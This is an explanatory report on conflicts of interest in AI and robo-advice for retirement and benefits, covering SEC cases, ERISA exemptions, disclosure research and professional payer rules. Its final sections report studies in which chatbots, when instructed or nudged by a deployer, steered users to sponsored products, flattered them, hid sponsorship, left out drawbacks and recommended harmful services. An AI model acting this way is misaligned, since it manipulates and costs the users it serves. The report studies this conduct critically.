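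Ally's group earned money from customers' cash less directly than Schwab did. An outside broker held the cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's own. The broker collected interest and paid part of it to Ally's brokerage company as a rebate, while Ally's bank earned money by lending out its share of the deposits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) found that Ally had chosen to keep 30% in cash partly to make up for the advisory fee it wasn't charging. Ally had also considered other factors, and it told customers that the cash was a buffer against risk, but it did not disclose the revenue motive until August 2025.

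Ally also told customers for three years that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory. It used the theory for the 70% of each account that it invested in securities, but not to set the 30% cash allocation.

Ally settled in March 2026 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to send the order to affected customers and to pay a $500,000 penalty, which went to the US Treasury. Manatt points out that the SEC did not find that investors had lost money, and the order did not require Ally to give up any gains. The penalty equals about $6 for each of Ally's 79,943 advisory clients, not all of whom had the account. The order doesn't give Ally's revenue from the cash, so it is unclear whether the conflict was still profitable after the penalty.

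At both firms, the algorithm worked as intended. A test for software errors would have found that it correctly put exactly 30% of an Ally account in cash. The evidence of a conflict was in people's reasons for choosing that figure. For a benefits assistant, similar evidence might be an email explaining why someone added a line about managed accounts to the system prompt, or an early list of documents that included a guide to staying in the plan.

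The cases also show that an adviser has some room to keep a conflict if it discloses it. Both were about what the firms told customers, and Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges With Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes that the Ally case relied on the duty to disclose conflicts, not on the broader duty of care. The SEC did not order Ally to hold less cash. An adviser that discloses a conflict must still give advice in the client's best interest, but a firm could reasonably conclude from these settlements that its most urgent task was to revise its disclosures.

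### The computer-model exemption

In workplace plans, ERISA generally forbids fiduciary advisers to recommend investments that bring extra fees to themselves or their affiliates (companies in the same group). In 2006, as more members began choosing their own investments, Congress created two exemptions from this ban to make professional advice easier to get. The Department of Labor's *Investment Advice* (2011) put them into practice.

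The Department of Labor's *29 CFR § 2550.408g-1* sets the conditions for the computer-model exemption. A recordkeeper might, for example, manage six of the 20 funds in a 401(k) plan and want its software to recommend investments to members. The software must use generally accepted investment theories, take fees into account, and ask about the member's age, time horizon, attitude to risk, other assets and preferences. It must consider all 20 funds, unless the member asks to leave some out. It may not "inappropriately favor" the recordkeeper's six funds, or any other investments that may earn more for the recordkeeper or its affiliates.

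Before using the software, the recordkeeper must get written certification from an expert who had no part in developing it and has no significant ties to the recordkeeper. The expert must explain how they tested the software and report any limits placed on the testing. If the recordkeeper changes the software in a way that might affect its compliance, it must get a new certification before members use the new version.

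The arrangement also needs approval from a plan fiduciary, such as the employer's retirement committee, that neither offers the advice nor supplies the plan's investments. However, a firm can itself approve the use of its software in its own employees' plan if it regularly offers the same service to plans it has no connection with.

Members must get a free written notice before the first piece of investment advice. Among other things, it must tell them:

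- what the adviser and its affiliates earn from the advice, from resulting investments and from any rollover
- what ties the adviser has to the recommended investments
- how it will use their information
- that it is acting as a fiduciary
- that they can hire a different adviser with no stake in the outcome

Every year, an independent auditor checks the arrangement and reports within 60 days to the recordkeeper and the fiduciary who approved it. The auditor can't have helped to develop or certify the software, and is allowed to check a sample of the advice. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that analysed the rule in 2011, explains that a firm loses its exemption only for the affected transactions if the breaches are isolated. If they form a deliberate pattern, it can lose the exemption for the whole period, and the resulting taxes could be large.

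These conditions would probably have stopped an arrangement like Ally's in a workplace plan. An expert would have asked why every customer needed exactly 30% in cash, and replacing the fee would not have been an acceptable reason. The ban on favouritism also covers affiliates' income, so it would have applied even though the income went to other companies in the group.

The protection has a large gap, though. The test requires the software to compare investments available under the plan with each other, but not to compare staying in the plan with leaving, and TIAA's managed-account business depended on that decision.

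### Fee levelling

Congress's other exemption, fee levelling, regulates the adviser's pay instead of the software. Neither a firm that uses it nor the firm's employees may receive anything that varies with the investments a member chooses, including commissions, bonuses, awards and promotions. A bonus scheme like TIAA's would clearly breach this rule if it rewarded advice on a plan's funds. A bonus based on company-wide profits may be acceptable if income from the advice and the recommended investments has almost no effect on it.

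Fee levelling doesn't require anyone to certify an algorithm, although the authorisation, disclosures and yearly audit still apply. It also lets a person give the advice, which suits members who want to talk through a decision.

The fee-levelling condition is weak because it does not cover affiliates unless they also give the advice. For example, an advice company could charge $50 per member per year, whatever the member chooses, while its sister company earns 0.5% a year on the group's funds and nothing on outside ones. The advice company would meet the condition even though the group earns more when members choose its funds. Ally Invest might also have met it, since the rebate went to its sister brokerage. The Department rejected requests to extend the condition to affiliates because it read the statute as limiting only the adviser's own pay.

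The computer-model exemption offers the better protection when the adviser is an AI assistant, because a rule about pay affects only the people who write the assistant's instructions, and they may work for a company whose income the rule doesn't restrict.

### How much do firms use the exemption?

Nobody seems to publish a count of firms that use the computer-model exemption. A count would be hard to produce because, under the regulation, auditors of workplace arrangements send their reports to the advice firm and the approving fiduciary, not to the Department. Firms must report breaches to the Department only when the advice concerns individual retirement accounts.

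Certified models may well have seen only modest use. Firms already had an alternative, which the Department had approved in a 2001 letter to the financial company SunAmerica. Under it, a fund company hires an independent expert to design the advice, and independent programmers turn the expert's method into software. The fund company can't change the results, and the expert's pay can't depend on what the fund company earns from them. Morgan Lewis reported in 2011 that several firms had adopted this approach, while others were waiting to see whether there would be demand for certified models.

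Some firms disliked the SunAmerica arrangement because they wanted to present the advice as their own. The computer-model exemption allows this, but the firm has to pay for certification and yearly audits. It also can't add its own recommendations to the software's unless a member asks for them unprompted. Many firms can do without the exemption by offering only education or charging the same fee whatever the member chooses. The Department also declined a request to extend the 2011 rule to the running of managed accounts, so a firm that wanted to sell them had less reason to pay for certification.

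The SunAmerica arrangement arguably protects members better, because an outsider designs the advice rather than reviewing the conflicted firm's design. It would be harder to apply to a benefits assistant, because the assistant's answers depend on plan documents that the sponsor or recordkeeper must supply.

### The SEC's 2017 guidance

Outside workplace plans, the SEC relied on the general duties of investment advisers. In February 2017, its staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet those duties. The staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, describe its assumptions and limits, and explain how much a human is involved. The staff also suggested that firms disclose who else helped develop the algorithm and any conflict this creates. For example, a developer might offer a firm a discount because the algorithm directs clients to products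 that pay the developer.

The staff also warned that a robo-adviser with no human to ask follow-up questions may miss contradictions in a client's questionnaire answers, such as wanting high growth but being unable to accept any losses. They suggested that firms design their questionnaires to catch these contradictions, for instance by alerting the client. A conversational assistant could handle this better than the robo-advisers of 2017 because it can ask the client what they meant.

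The guidance created no new obligations and treated conflicts mainly as something to disclose. Schwab's misleading disclosures continued until November 2018, well over a year after the guidance appeared.

### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023, the SEC, then under Gary Gensler, voted three to two to propose a much stricter rule for brokers and investment advisers that used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account when it interacted with investors. If this put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

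The SEC argued that software can learn what makes each investor act, and can repeat a biased suggestion to huge numbers of people before anyone notices. Disclosure works badly here because investors may not understand the technology, and the firm may not fully understand it either.

Under such a rule, Schwab would have had to choose the cash share without regard to its bank's income, or show that the income did not put its interests ahead of customers'. Better disclosure alone would not have been enough. The rule would also have covered a broker's retirement assistant that had learned to mention managed accounts more often to members with large balances, but not an employer's health-plan assistant.

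Critics, including the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected most strongly to its breadth. The definition of technology was so wide that it could include a spreadsheet, and a firm could have a conflict merely because its software factored in the firm's profits. Firms said they would have to test ordinary tools at great expense, and might withdraw useful ones rather than defend them. Many also argued that brokers and advisers already had to act in clients' best interest, and that computer-generated recommendations should not face a stricter standard.

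The objection to the definition was sound, because a rule that treats a budget spreadsheet like a system trained to increase trading will produce a lot of paperwork and may not make the harmful system any safer. The argument about existing duties is weaker, because Schwab and Ally already had those duties and their conflicts still lasted more than three years and nearly six years, respectively. A narrower rule could have barred firms from factoring their own revenue into any software that makes personal recommendations, without covering every office calculation.

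In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule on conflicts of interest in automated advice, along with 13 other proposals. It said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act on the subject.

### What examiners look for

Without a specific rule, the SEC's examiners do much of the day-to-day supervision. They inspect firms and can refer problems to the agency's enforcement staff. They also publish their priorities each year. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* makes clear that these have no legal force, but firms can use them to see what examiners are likely to ask about.

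The SEC's 2026 examination priorities, released in November 2025, included automated investment advice. According to ArentFox Schiff's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*, examiners planned to check whether firms described their technology accurately, ran it as they had said they would, produced advice that suited each investor, and had controls to keep that advice within the rules, including for older investors.

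In June 2026, SEC examiners warned investment advisers about conflicts of interest in handling clients' cash. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Conflicts of Interest* describes advisers that recommended moving clients' cash into programmes that earned the advisers money, some of them run by affiliates, without full disclosure. Four years after the Schwab settlement, this kind of conflict was still common enough for the SEC to issue a general warning.

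The SEC's 2027 examination priorities, announced on 23 October (SEC, 2026), again include conflicts of interest and also cover emerging technologies such as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners will look at whether financial incentives could make advice less impartial. They will also review brokers' rollover recommendations and whether brokers consider costs and reasonable alternatives.

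The SEC's 2026 exam priorities concentrated on what firms claimed about their own AI, while the 2027 priorities put more weight on protecting firms from AI-enabled attacks such as faked voices (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*). An examiner could still ask why a recordkeeper's assistant keeps suggesting rollovers, but would do so under the general rules on conflicts. SEC examiners also have no authority over most employers and health insurers as such, so they will never examine many benefits assistants.

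### Certifying a conversation

Of all these measures, the computer-model exemption comes closest to an independent check on an assistant's loyalty. But it assumes that an expert can examine software before launch and predict fairly well what it will recommend. If a portfolio model uses 40 possible ages, ten risk scores and 20 time horizons, a computer can test all 8,000 combinations. No one can test an assistant that exhaustively, because members can phrase a question in an unlimited number of ways and a language model may answer the same question differently on different days.

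The rule on fresh certification causes more trouble. A firm might revise a portfolio model once a year, but the team behind an assistant may edit its prompt every week and add documents whenever the plan changes. The language model's developer may also release a new version. Any of these changes could make the assistant favour the recordkeeper's funds. The deployer would find it very hard to maintain the assistant if every change required a new certificate, but without any recertification the certificate would soon describe software that members no longer used.

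The condition that members receive only the certified software's advice is also hard to meet. In January 2009, the Department issued a version of the rule that would have let advisers add their own advice to the software's results. It withdrew that version after commenters questioned whether the safeguards would control advisers' conflicts. A chatbot can raise the same problem by adding advice that no expert certified. For example, if the certified software recommends 60% shares and 40% bonds and the member asks what this means, the chatbot might explain, then add that many people who worry about losses prefer the recordkeeper's own low-risk fund.

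The exception for members who ask for more advice without prompting doesn't help much, because chatbots often end a reply by offering to say more, and a member who accepts has been prompted.

A deployer could reduce these problems by using a certified calculator to choose the investments and limiting the language model to conversation, as InvestStream does with its projections. The language model can still influence the result through the information it gives the calculator. For example, a 58-year-old might write, "I'd hate to lose money, but I know I need growth," which the language model has to turn into a risk score. If a score of 3 puts 40% of her savings in the recordkeeper's low-risk fund and a score of 6 puts 10% there, the model's interpretation of that sentence determines where 30% of her savings go, even though the calculator is unbiased. The deployer could ask her to confirm the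 score before the calculator uses it, and the expert could test how the language model converts members' words into scores.

Favouritism is also harder to define in a conversation. An expert can measure how much money a portfolio model puts into the recordkeeper's funds. But a chatbot could show everyone the same three funds in the same order and describe one as "popular with people like you". The regulation does not explain how to decide whether that description inappropriately favours the fund.

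Other conditions need little or no change. An independent committee can authorise a chatbot as easily as a calculator, and the notice about fees and affiliations can appear before the first recommendation. A yearly audit is still useful, but the auditor would need transcripts and a way to detect what the assistant leaves out.

But the exemption matters only when an assistant gives investment advice as a fiduciary. So a company can generally use an assistant to recommend the health plan that costs the employer least, or a lump sum instead of a pension, without asking an independent expert to certify anything.

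## Is it enough to disclose who pays?

Where the law doesn't require a certified model, the usual safeguard is a notice that tells the member who pays for the assistant and what the payer may gain. Firms like notices partly because they cost little and don't require changes to the business arrangement. How well a notice protects members depends on what they can do with the information.

### Four ways to deal with a conflict

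Suppose a recordkeeper sells managed accounts and its assistant answers questions about rollovers. There are four common remedies, from the strictest to the mildest:

1. **Prohibit the conduct.** The assistant may not recommend the recordkeeper's own account.
2. **Remove the incentive.** The recordkeeper earns the same amount whether the member moves or stays.
3. **Insulate the adviser.** The recordkeeper keeps its incentive, but an independent expert writes the assistant's instructions on rollovers and the sales department can't change them.
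4. **Disclose and obtain consent.** The recordkeeper explains what it earns, and the member decides whether to continue.

ERISA's ban on self-dealing is an example of the first remedy, fee levelling of the second, and the SunAmerica arrangement of the third. The stricter remedies also have drawbacks. A ban, for example, would stop the assistant from recommending a managed account even to someone who would benefit from one.

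Regulators often combine remedies for conflicts of interest, but they nearly always include disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call it the one constant across such policies. They also mention a structural alternative, which is to separate auditing from consulting at accounting firms.

### What counts as informed consent?

Under an SEC interpretation (Federal Register, 2019), an investment adviser must eliminate a conflict of interest or at least expose it through "full and fair disclosure", and the client must give informed consent. The interpretation applies to robo-advisers, so it would also apply to an assistant that a registered investment adviser uses to advise its clients, but not to an employer's health-plan guide.

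The disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and accept or reject it. An adviser that already has a conflict can't just say that it "may" have one, so "We may receive compensation from affiliates" would usually be too vague. A better notice would be "If you move $200,000 into our managed account, we will earn about $1,600 a year more than if you leave it in the plan."

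Clients can give informed consent implicitly, by starting or continuing to use the adviser after receiving the disclosure. The adviser doesn't have to establish that a particular client understood the disclosure, but it can't rely on consent if it knew or should have known that the client didn't. When a conflict is too complex to explain clearly to an ordinary investor, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until a clear explanation is possible.

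A client can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty or agree in advance to every conflict the adviser might have. Even if the client consents to a particular conflict, that doesn't excuse bad advice.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that people who know their adviser profits from a high estimate don't discount it enough, and that disclosure can make the advice itself more biased.

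Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds. The others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high.

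The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of $16.48. Those with a conflict suggested $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about it, and $24.16 when they did.

The guessers became somewhat more sceptical after the disclosure. The average gap between the advice and the guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64, too little to offset the extra $4 in the advice, and the average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Guessers' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, while advisers' earnings rose from $1.50 to $1.86, though both changes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The task was also flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess closer to the truth.

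Cain suggests two reasons for the increase in bias. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

A second experiment used local house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested about $255,000. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined exaggeration and moral licensing further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sunita Sah later repeated the main study from that article and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' estimates, but when she combined her results with the original ones, listeners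 earned less with disclosure than without it.

### When disclosure helps

It matters that the advisers in these experiments were amateurs and that they couldn't refuse the conflict. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, who are often trained to put clients first. Among amateurs, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Sah attributes these results to disclosure reminding advisers of what they think people in their position are supposed to do.

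In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) studied advisers who knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and advised people who could see only a small part of it. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, disclosure backfired as before. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between pay that rewarded accurate guesses and pay that rewarded high ones. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

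Disclosure therefore works best when it leads the adviser to give up the conflict of interest. A benefits vendor that had to state its commission in every relevant conversation might decide to charge a flat fee instead.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical of the experiments that favour disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real conflicts often bias people who believe they are being honest. A recordkeeper's staff may sincerely think that most members need a managed account, and a notice about fees won't make them doubt it.

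These studies apply only partly to AI assistants. Any moral licensing would affect the people who write the assistant's instructions. They might feel freer to promote the company's account once the legal department has added a notice. The finding that listeners discount too little applies more directly, because it concerns the person receiving the advice. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was far too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference.

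### "Sponsored" labels on a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure with AI advisers. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books shown to be sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

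| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

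Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chatbot. Telling the model to persuade led to a large increase in how often participants chose them. Participants were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly, and these seem to have been its most effective methods. A pension assistant could do the same by describing a managed account warmly and the old plan as "an option that may limit your choices".

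The share choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, in a separate experiment. Even if the labels caused the whole drop, most of the persuasive effect remained.

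Pensions differ from books in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. A book costs a few dollars, and because the sponsored titles were random, choosing one did readers little harm. Someone moving $200,000 has more reason to slow down, compare fees and ask a relative. But few members can tell whether a fee of 1.1% is reasonable, whereas readers know what books they like. A pension assistant may also know the member's age and balance, and carry the employer's name. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to financial products.

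The 61.2% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many members would accept a rollover. The weak effect of the labels is more likely to carry over, because a label identifies the favoured product without showing the member how the chatbot has undersold the others. The experiment also didn't measure how often deployers give such instructions.

### When someone else pays the lawyer

Lawyers have long represented one person while another pays. The American Bar Association publishes model rules that states adopt with changes. Model Rule 1.8(f), which appears in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.8 Conflict of Interest*, allows a lawyer to accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the lawyer's judgement remains independent, and the lawyer protects the client's confidences.

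The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* says that those who pay for someone else's lawyer often want to spend as little as possible and to learn how the case is going. Employers may want the same from a benefits assistant. Sometimes the lawyer only needs the client to consent to the fact of the payment and the payer's identity. If the arrangement creates a significant risk that the lawyer will represent the client less fully, the client must confirm consent in writing, and some conflicts are too serious for consent to cure.

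An adviser can lose independence even if the payer never gives an improper order. The Daily Journal's *Who is paying the bills?* cites a 2008 California decision, *Sharp v. Next Entertainment*, on the risk that a lawyer will try to "please the payor rather than the client", especially if the lawyer hopes for more work. A vendor that wants an employer to renew its contract has a similar reason to please the employer.

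In *Wood v. Georgia* (1981), three employees of an adult cinema and bookshop were fined for distributing obscene material. Their employer had promised to pay such fines but didn't, and the employees faced jail. The lawyer their employer had provided argued that jailing people too poor to pay was unconstitutional, which could help the employer in later cases. He hadn't asked the trial judge for smaller fines, which might have helped the employees more. The Supreme Court couldn't tell whether the employer had influenced his strategy, so it sent the case back for a hearing. The ABA's code at the time already barred lawyers from letting a payer direct their judgement.

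### When the company is the client

A company's lawyer is in a different position, because the company is both the payer and the client. When the company's interests are adverse to those of its employees, Model Rule 1.13(f), which appears in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client*, requires the lawyer to explain to them that the company is the client. Under the official comment, the lawyer should tell these employees that there is a conflict, that the lawyer can't represent them, and that they may want their own lawyer.

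The rule gives employees little control over who learns what they tell the lawyer. What they say as part of their job is confidential, but the protection belongs to the company, which can later share the information with others.

Employees can easily misunderstand who their organisation's lawyer represents. The ABA's Formal Opinion 514, issued in January 2025, warns that people who receive legal advice on an organisation's behalf may assume the lawyer is advising them too, according to the ABA Journal's *Employees, shareholders and others can get confused about an organization counsel's client*. The opinion covers lawyers who advise an organisation through people with their own legal interests at stake, such as managers who could face personal liability, according to the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025).

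*United States v. Ruehle* (2009) shows how the warning can fail. William Ruehle, the finance chief of the chipmaker Broadcom, talked to the company's lawyers about its stock options. Their firm, which was also representing him personally in related lawsuits, later passed his statements to the company's auditors and the government. The lawyers said they had warned him they were acting for Broadcom, but the trial judge didn't believe he had received an adequate warning. An appeals court still let prosecutors use the statements, because Ruehle had known the information was meant for the auditors.

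### Defence lawyers paid by insurers

When someone sues a driver or homeowner, the defendant's liability insurer often chooses and pays the defence lawyer. Rule 1.8(f) applies, though states differ on whether the insurer is also a client. Consent can be rather weak, since policyholders usually accept the arrangement when they buy the policy. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *How to Get Paid by Someone Other Than the Client* notes that California's former rule had a comment exempting some insurance situations.

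Usually both the insurer and the policyholder want to defeat the claim. But their interests conflict if, for example, the policy covers accidents but not deliberate harm, because the insurer then saves money if the evidence shows that the policyholder acted on purpose.

In *Parsons v. Continental National American Group* (1976), an insurer hired a lawyer to defend a 14-year-old boy who had attacked his neighbours. The lawyer obtained a confidential file on the boy and told the insurer that it suggested he had acted deliberately. The insurer then used this information to deny cover. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the insurer couldn't benefit from the lawyer's breach of confidence.

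Insurers can also weaken a defence by controlling its cost. Some required lawyers to get approval before hiring experts or taking other important steps. In 2000, the Montana Supreme Court held that lawyers couldn't accept such a requirement, because it interfered with their independent judgement.

California has a stronger remedy for serious conflicts. Since a 1984 decision involving Cumis Insurance Society, a policyholder can generally choose an independent lawyer, paid by the insurer, when a dispute over cover creates a conflict that the insurer's lawyer could influence.

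### Company doctors

Employers hire doctors to examine job applicants, treat injuries and decide whether someone is fit to work. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, a doctor who examines a worker for an employer must explain this relationship before collecting health information. The doctor must assess the worker objectively, whatever the employer would prefer, and tell the worker about important health findings. The employer should receive only what it needs for the decision, such as "no heavy lifting for six weeks", not the whole medical record.

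Company doctors have sometimes failed workers by not telling them they were ill. In a 1949 report, Kenneth Smith, a doctor at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, wrote that workers whose X-rays showed early lung disease had not been told. He reasoned that they weren't yet disabled and could go on working in peace, while the company benefited from their experience.

Courts were often slow to help in such cases because a doctor who examined someone for an employer was not, in the usual sense, that person's doctor. In *Reed v. Bojarski* (2001), the New Jersey Supreme Court took a stricter view. A doctor had examined Arnold Reed for an employer without telling him that his chest X-ray showed a potentially serious abnormality. Reed later died of Hodgkin's disease. The court held that the doctor had to tell him directly and couldn't leave that to the company that had ordered the examination.

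### What an employer-paid assistant could do

An assistant could easily meet the first condition by saying who pays. Raymond James already tells employees that it pays TIFIN for the platform that introduces them to its advisers. The assistant could also follow the doctors' example by volunteering urgent facts, such as the deadline for an appeal.

Confidentiality is technically simple but may be commercially unwelcome. A deployer could tell the employer only how many questions members asked on each topic, and keep transcripts from managers and sales staff. Businessolver's offer of real-time access to transcripts would be hard to reconcile with the lawyers' rule unless members had agreed to it. Even totals can reveal too much in a small workplace. If a company has 12 employees and its monthly report lists one question about maternity cover, the manager may be able to guess who asked.

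Independence is the hardest condition to meet because the payer often writes the assistant's instructions. Lawyers and doctors can refuse an improper request, and they risk their licences if they comply. An assistant has no licence to lose, and a deployer can't assume the language model will refuse. The closest substitute is to have someone outside the payer's control write and approve the instructions for decisions where the payer has a stake. For a serious dispute, such as a refused claim, the employer could copy California's approach and pay for a human adviser the member chooses.

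A company lawyer who tells an employee, "I work for your employer, not for you," must also make clear that the employee can't rely on the lawyer for representation. An employer might prefer this model for its assistant. But an assistant that gives the same warning and then recommends a lump sum follows only the first part of the rule, because a recommendation invites the employee to rely on it.

### Consent without an alternative

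Consent protects people best when they can refuse without much difficulty. The SEC's interpretation relies on this, because the SEC expects that clients who dislike a conflict can try to renegotiate or find another adviser, and that advisers may drop a conflict rather than risk losing them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, similarly suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

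A member usually can't put this pressure on a workplace assistant, because the employer or trustees chose it. Someone with ten days left to pick a health plan can click "I agree", wait for the call centre, pay an adviser or ask a public chatbot that has no access to their records. If they click, they are probably choosing the quickest way to get an answer rather than accepting the payer's conflict of interest. Continued use of the assistant is even weaker evidence of consent.

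Employers can make consent more meaningful by letting members get the same information from a person who has no sales target, without a longer wait or a tighter deadline. The assistant could also ask for consent when the member is about to make a relevant decision. A notice about managed-account fees means much more to a 60-year-old about to move their savings than it did when they enrolled in the plan at 30.

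Someone with the power to refuse could also review the conflict on members' behalf. A retirement committee can reject a recordkeeper's terms or hire a competitor, so its approval is a stronger check than a member's click to accept a disclosure. But if the employer stands to gain, as it often does from a lump-sum offer, a committee of its own managers has the same conflict. In that case, an independent fiduciary or trustees elected by the members would have to give the approval.

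## Whom do current language models favour when deployer and user want different things?

The companies that train language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish rules on how their models should treat a deployer's instructions. Researchers have also tested what models do when a deployer's preference would cost the user money.

### What the model developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the deployer (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), then the user's requests. If the deployer and the user want different things, the model is supposed to follow the deployer unless OpenAI's rules forbid it.

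In one of the document's examples, a shop called Acme instructs the model not to bring up other shops and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging the others. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, OpenAI counts it as correct for the model to decline and offer to describe Acme's similar products. If the deployer were a recordkeeper, the equivalent reply to a member who wanted to leave their savings in the plan might be, "I can't help with that, but I can tell you about our managed account."

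Deployers can't override OpenAI's highest rules, which mostly forbid things like breaking the law or causing physical harm. OpenAI also says it will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back against a request that goes against the user's best interests.

Some of OpenAI's commitments cover only its own products. It promises to give ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to be open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, but it only encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same.

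The rule against chasing revenue has a similar gap. It bars a model from making it a goal to earn money for OpenAI or another language-model company, but doesn't mention the deployer's revenue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this rule as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to pay for an upgrade should therefore get a fair comparison, but a member who asks a recordkeeper's assistant about the recordkeeper's managed account can't rely on the same rule.

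OpenAI gives deployers this much freedom because it expects businesses that restrict their users too heavily to lose out in an open market. That expectation makes sense for a shop, but members of a workplace plan usually can't choose a different assistant. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include some on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, but none on conflicts between deployers and users.

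Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution. The January 2026 version compares a deployer to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions the model should follow without asking for reasons. Deployers may restrict the model's help but may not turn it against users. Whatever the deployer wants, the model should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them or manipulate them against their interests. It should also volunteer useful information by default, although a deployer's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this.

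Under either set of rules, an employer could confine its assistant to questions about the company's benefits. The difficult instructions are subtler than an order to lie. A recordkeeper might write, "Describe the managed account first, and don't raise the option of staying in the plan unless the member asks." The recordkeeper has an ordinary commercial reason for this, and the assistant could obey without saying anything false. But a member who never asks could lose tens of thousands of dollars in fees and missed growth. In each conversation, the model has to judge whether the instruction only limits its help or makes it work against the member.

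### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families make such judgements when acting as a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested but did not require that the model prioritise airlines that paid the booking site a commission. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's opinion of a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

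In the main experiment, a user asked for a recommendation and the model chose between two flights, a sponsored one and another that cost just over half as much. Details in the request, such as the user's occupation, suggested that the user was either well off or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

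This was one of seven situations in which the company and the user wanted different things. The researchers derived the situations from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation and from American advertising rules.

| Situation | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, one sponsored and dearer | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
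| The user asks to buy a product that isn't sponsored | Interrupt with a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at times, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
| The user wants information about both products | Lie about the sponsored one or flatter it | The researchers detected no false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast flattered it about 95% of the time |
| The model brings up a sponsored product | Keep quiet about the sponsorship | Models kept quiet 65% of the time on average |
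| The sponsored product has a drawback | Leave the drawback out | Models left out prices 21% of the time on average |
| The model can do a task itself | Send the user to a sponsored service | All models did the task, but several added an advert |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | All but one of the ten models tested did so at least 60% of the time |

In the main experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning made no significant difference.

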